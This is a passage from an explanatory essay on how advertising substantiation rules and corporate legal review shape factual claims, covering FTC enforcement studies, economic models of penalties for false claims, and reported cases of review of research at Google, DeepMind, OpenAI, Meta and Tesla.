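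This is the best evidence that strict enforcement makes factual claims rarer, but some of the missing claims may have been false, and buyers were better off without any that were. The requirement to hold evidence stayed in force after 1981, so the comparison is between levels of enforcement. The year 1981 is also a rough dividing line. Of the 101 substantiation cases the FTC brought from 1969 to 1982, 47 came between 1974 and 1976, and it was already bringing far fewer by 1977.

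Pauline Ippolito and Janis Pappalardo, in a staff report for the FTC, reviewed 11,647 food advertisements from eight leading magazines between 1977 and 1997, a period in which the rules on nutrition claims changed several times. They found a sustained movement toward claims about specific nutrients, so food advertising did not simply become vaguer under regulation. A food company can measure the fat in a cracker cheaply, so it can easily meet the duty to hold evidence for its claim. It is much harder for an AI developer to measure whether its assistant is "accurate".

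Sauer and Leffler (1990), in *Did the Federal Trade Commission's Advertising Substantiation Program Promote More Credible Advertising?*, asked whether the public came to trust advertising more. They looked at how heavily companies advertised, which media they chose, how the wealth of media companies changed, and how new entrants fared. If buyers believe advertisements more readily, each one is worth more to the seller, and a newcomer without a reputation should benefit especially. They concluded that the program had made advertising more credible.

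Buyers may trust advertisements more because they assume that somebody is checking, so greater credibility does not show greater accuracy. The program also combined a new legal standard with more vigorous enforcement, which makes it hard to tell which mattered. Howard Beales, an FTC official, had made the same criticism of earlier research at a 1984 meeting, whose papers appear in the FTC's *Consumer Protection Conference*. The agency alleged deception in 76% of its 46 advertising cases from 1970 to 1972, and alleged that advertisers lacked evidence in 73% of its 60 cases from 1973 to 1975. Beales thought the agency was largely pursuing the same misconduct with a more efficient tool.

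At the same meeting, Richard Higgins of the FTC and Fred McChesney of Emory University argued that the duty to test helped large companies by burdening their small competitors, because a test costs about the same whatever the seller's size. A $50,000 test would take 5% of the revenue of an AI startup with $1 million in sales, but a negligible share of a large developer's. They reported that shares in 54 leading advertisers beat the market by almost one percentage point a month between April 1970, when the FTC announced its case against Pfizer, and the July 1972 ruling. Beales replied that large advertisers would also gain if the program made advertising more believable, so the share prices don't show which explanation is right.

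Another set of figures from the meeting relates more directly to accuracy. In their earlier work on advertising agencies, Leffler and Sauer reported that NAD objected to 132 advertisements in 1973–75, 143 in 1976–78 and 138 in 1979–81, about 30% of its cases in each period. Over the same periods, the FTC's substantiation cases fell from 44 to 26 to 17. If fear of the FTC had been holding back unsupported claims, NAD should have found more of them as that fear faded. This is weak evidence, because NAD chose which advertisements to examine, but it gives no sign that advertisers became careless. They may have kept the review procedures they had already set up.

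### When a strict rule silences honest sellers

Economists have asked whether a duty to test adds anything when false claims are already illegal. Corts examines this in *Inducing Information Provision Through Competition Policy*, an early version of *Prohibitions on False and Unsubstantiated Claims* (2013). The paper considers a company that has a private estimate of how likely its product is to be good and must pay to find out for certain.

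As a simplified example, suppose the transcription company would earn $100,000 from advertising "97% accurate", and its founder is 90% sure the figure is right. A test costs $20,000. If the company tests first and publishes the claim only if it is true, it can expect 0.9 × $100,000 − $20,000, or $70,000. If it publishes without testing and would pay a penalty *F* for a false claim, it can expect $100,000 − 0.1*F*. Testing is the better choice once the penalty exceeds $300,000, so a heavy enough penalty for false claims would lead the company to test even without a separate rule requiring it.

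Now suppose the test costs $150,000. The company would not buy it, because the claim cannot earn that much. With a $500,000 penalty for false claims, the company would publish the untested figure only if it were more than 80% sure of it. A buyer who understood this could infer that level of confidence from the claim. A lawyer who enforces the substantiation rule would cut the claim, and the buyer would lose that information.

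According to *False Advertising* (Rhodes and Wilson, 2017), Corts's own results follow a similar pattern. Heavy penalties that end false claims are best when a company can learn its product's quality cheaply. When learning is expensive, lighter penalties can be better because they leave room for informed guesses, some of which will be wrong.

The argument depends on companies expecting a penalty, and a first breach of Section 5 usually brings none. Without a penalty, a founder who is 30% sure of a claim will publish it as readily as one who is 90% sure, so buyers learn nothing from the claim. A company lawyer who insists on a test partly makes up for the missing penalty.

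Rhodes and Wilson reach a more surprising result, that buyers are sometimes better off if the law tolerates some lies. They model a single seller who knows whether its product is good or poor. Under a heavy penalty, a poor seller tells the truth. Under a very light one, every seller claims high quality and buyers ignore the claim. Under a moderate one, the poor seller lies some of the time. If a share *x* of products are poor and a poor seller lies with probability *m*, a buyer who sees the claim should believe it with probability

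(1 − *x*) / ((1 − *x*) + *xm*).

If 20% of products are poor and the seller of a poor product lies half the time, a product claimed to be good has about an 89% chance of being good. Buyers' doubts force even the seller of a good product to charge less. Lies therefore hurt people who buy the poor product and help people who buy the good one, because they pay less for it.

In the following example, based on their model, a good product is worth $20 to every buyer and a poor one $8. Each buyer also gets a personal benefit, which varies across buyers and is spread evenly between $0 and $10. Four products in five are good, and an extra copy costs nothing to make. The gains are averages over all potential buyers, including those who don't buy.

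| Advertising | Good product | Poor product | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers tell the truth | Price $20, gain $5.00 | Price $9, gain $4.05 | $4.81 |
| Every seller claims high quality | Price $17.60, gain $7.40 | Price $17.60, loss $4.60 | $5.00 |

Buyers gain 19 cents on average when sellers may lie, though one in five gets a bad deal. The result reverses if the poor product is dangerous. If it did $100 of damage instead of providing $8 of value, buyers would gain $4.00 on average with honest advertising and 45 cents if sellers may lie. So the model doesn't justify less careful legal review of claims about an AI system that reads medical scans.

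Its assumptions also limit how well it applies to chatbots. It assumes that buyers know how often sellers lie and adjust what they will pay, but someone who takes "98% accurate" at face value does neither, and will overpay. It also assumes that the seller has no competitors, whereas AI developers have many.

### Google's research papers

Most reports of lawyers changing what AI companies publish concern research papers. In December 2020 Reuters reported, based on internal documents and interviews with researchers, that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics. In this review, researchers consulted legal, policy and public relations staff. Reuters also reported that a senior manager had told a team writing about recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and that another team had softened a reference to mistakes made by Google Translate.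 Google declined to comment on the report.

That month Google also parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google had told her to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant research, including ways to make models more energy-efficient. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned.

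In February 2021 Reuters described an email in which Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, objected to legal edits to a paper showing that language models can reveal passages from their training data. He wrote that Google's lawyers had required changes such as "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone, and said the researchers had used some legal terms inaccurately. Both accounts can be true, because a word like "breach" has a legal meaning that a computer scientist may not intend, while "concerns" has none that would require a correction. The published paper kept its central finding, so review seems to have changed the wording much more than the science.

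Google told its researchers it would make the review process smoother and more consistent. Four years later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, which had absorbed much of that research group, had made publishing harder. Seven current and former researchers described tougher vetting, including a six-month delay for papers on generative AI that the company considered strategically important. One current employee said DeepMind had blocked research showing that Google's Gemini model was less capable or less safe than its rivals. The same person said DeepMind had also stopped a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because releasing it might look like retaliation.

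DeepMind said it was committed to research and was updating its policies while preserving its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company disputed that it blocked papers about security flaws. The evidence for a general tightening is fairly strong, since several researchers described it. The more serious allegation, about unfavorable results, comes from one unnamed employee. Much of the new vetting seems to protect trade secrets, which has little to do with advertising law.

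In December 2025 Wired reported a similar complaint at OpenAI, where the economist Tom Cunningham had left after telling colleagues that the company's economic research team was becoming a kind of advocacy arm. OpenAI replied that the team's analysis was rigorous and covered disruption as well as benefits. Nothing in the report suggests that lawyers were responsible, so it shows pressure on what a company publishes, not an effect of legal review.

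### Drafts that nobody sees

Outsiders almost never see a draft that a lawyer rejected, because legal privilege usually keeps it confidential and the company has little reason to publish it. Employees sometimes leak exchanges with lawyers, but they leak disputes rather than routine corrections.

Courts can also make companies disclose their lawyers' advice. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings to reduce the company's liability. The ruling came in the city's lawsuit against Meta over harm to teenagers on social media. The judge held that privilege did not protect those exchanges, because it does not cover legal advice that furthers a fraud. Meta called the advice routine and said it had deleted no findings. The case shows that legal review can distort research, but it concerns internal studies of social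 media, so it is little help in estimating how often lawyers distort AI advertisements.

Published claims alone can't show how much legal review changed them. If two AI companies each publish 100 claims, five of them false, one company's lawyers may have caught 40 other false claims, while the other's may have caught none because its engineers wrote careful drafts. Writers also learn what their lawyers will reject and stop proposing it, so even a complete set of drafts would understate the effect of review.

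Comparing companies with and without a review process would also be unreliable because companies that sell risky products or have already been sued are more likely to set one up. Review could then appear to cause the bad claims that led to it.

A company could learn more by having outside engineers rate the accuracy of its claims from before and after it introduced review, without knowing which were which. It would need about 300 claims from each period to reliably detect an improvement in accuracy from 70% to 80%. Any improvement could still have another cause, such as a better product. Introducing review first in half of its marketing teams, chosen at random, would solve most of that problem.

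### From numbers to slogans

Higgins and McChesney pointed out in 1984 that advertisers could escape the FTC's scrutiny by dropping factual claims, though puffery was an imperfect substitute. If company lawyers respond the same way, legal review should push marketing copy toward phrases nobody can test. The drop in objective claims that Abernethy and Franke found during the FTC's strict years fits this prediction.

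Large AI developers have lawyers who read their launch posts, and the posts are still full of benchmark scores. Programmers want the scores, and the developers have usually run the tests for their own research, so the evidence is already on file. Legal review is more likely to produce slogans where a proper test is expensive, as with claims about productivity. Microsoft could respond to NAD's criticism of its Copilot figures by explaining that they measured users' impressions, or by dropping them and saying that Copilot helps people "do more". Dropping them would be cheaper but would give buyers less information.

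Carlini's account is the most direct evidence of lawyers at an AI company choosing vaguer words, but they were softening a warning. There is no comparable evidence for promotional claims, so the claim that AI lawyers replace numbers with slogans is plausible but largely untested.

### Executives outside the process

A chief executive outranks the company's lawyers and may repeat in an interview a bold claim that they cut from a product page. In January 2021, for example, Elon Musk told Tesla investors that he was highly confident the company's cars would drive themselves more reliably than a human that year. Two months later, a Tesla engineer told California's DMV that one of Musk's tweets did not match "engineering reality", according to the agency's notes. Tesla's lawyers had meanwhile described the system to the DMV as driver assistance.

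Even a formal review requirement may not restrain such an executive. After the SEC accused Musk in 2018 of misleading investors on Twitter, Tesla agreed to oversee his posts, and a revised agreement in 2019 listed topics that needed a lawyer's approval. The SEC later complained to Tesla that Musk had posted about solar roof production and the share price without that approval. Tesla answered that the posts fell outside the list.

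These episodes show that an executive's statements can get less review than the company's website, but not that review moved claims from the website into those statements. Musk might have said the same things if Tesla had no lawyers. Evidence of such a shift would be a company whose official copy became more cautious after it tightened review, while its executives' posts became bolder. Researchers could look for this without seeing any drafts, because both kinds of text are public.

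A court may treat an executive's post about a product as advertising, so moving a claim into an unreviewed post would not remove the legal risk. The company would also find the claim harder to defend, because nobody would have checked whether the substantiation file supported it.

### Unflattering comparisons

Companies have reason to hide tests that their products lost, even without legal advice. Legal review also gives them a reason to drop some comparisons that their products won, because naming a competitor invites a challenge. The paper on ChatGPT that DeepMind allegedly blocked fits this pattern, although the reported worry was about appearances rather than a lawsuit.

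*The Information Content of Comparative Magazine Advertisements* (1983) found that advertisements comparing products contained more objective information than others. If lawyers cut comparisons first because they carry the most risk, buyers may lose some of the most useful advertising along with the unsupported boasts.

Some AI developers do publish results that favor a competitor. In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a test in which professionals judged AI-produced work from 44 occupations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, ahead of OpenAI's own GPT-5. OpenAI's reviewers allowed the release, although the company also had good commercial reasons for it, since other developers are more likely to trust and adopt a test that ranks a competitor's model first.

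Advertising law does not generally require a developer to publish unfavorable comparisons, but it does prohibit leaving them out when the omission makes a published claim misleading. A lawyer who applies the net impression test carefully should therefore ask marketing for the scores it left out of a benchmark table. In that situation, legal review would lead to unfavorable comparisons being made public.
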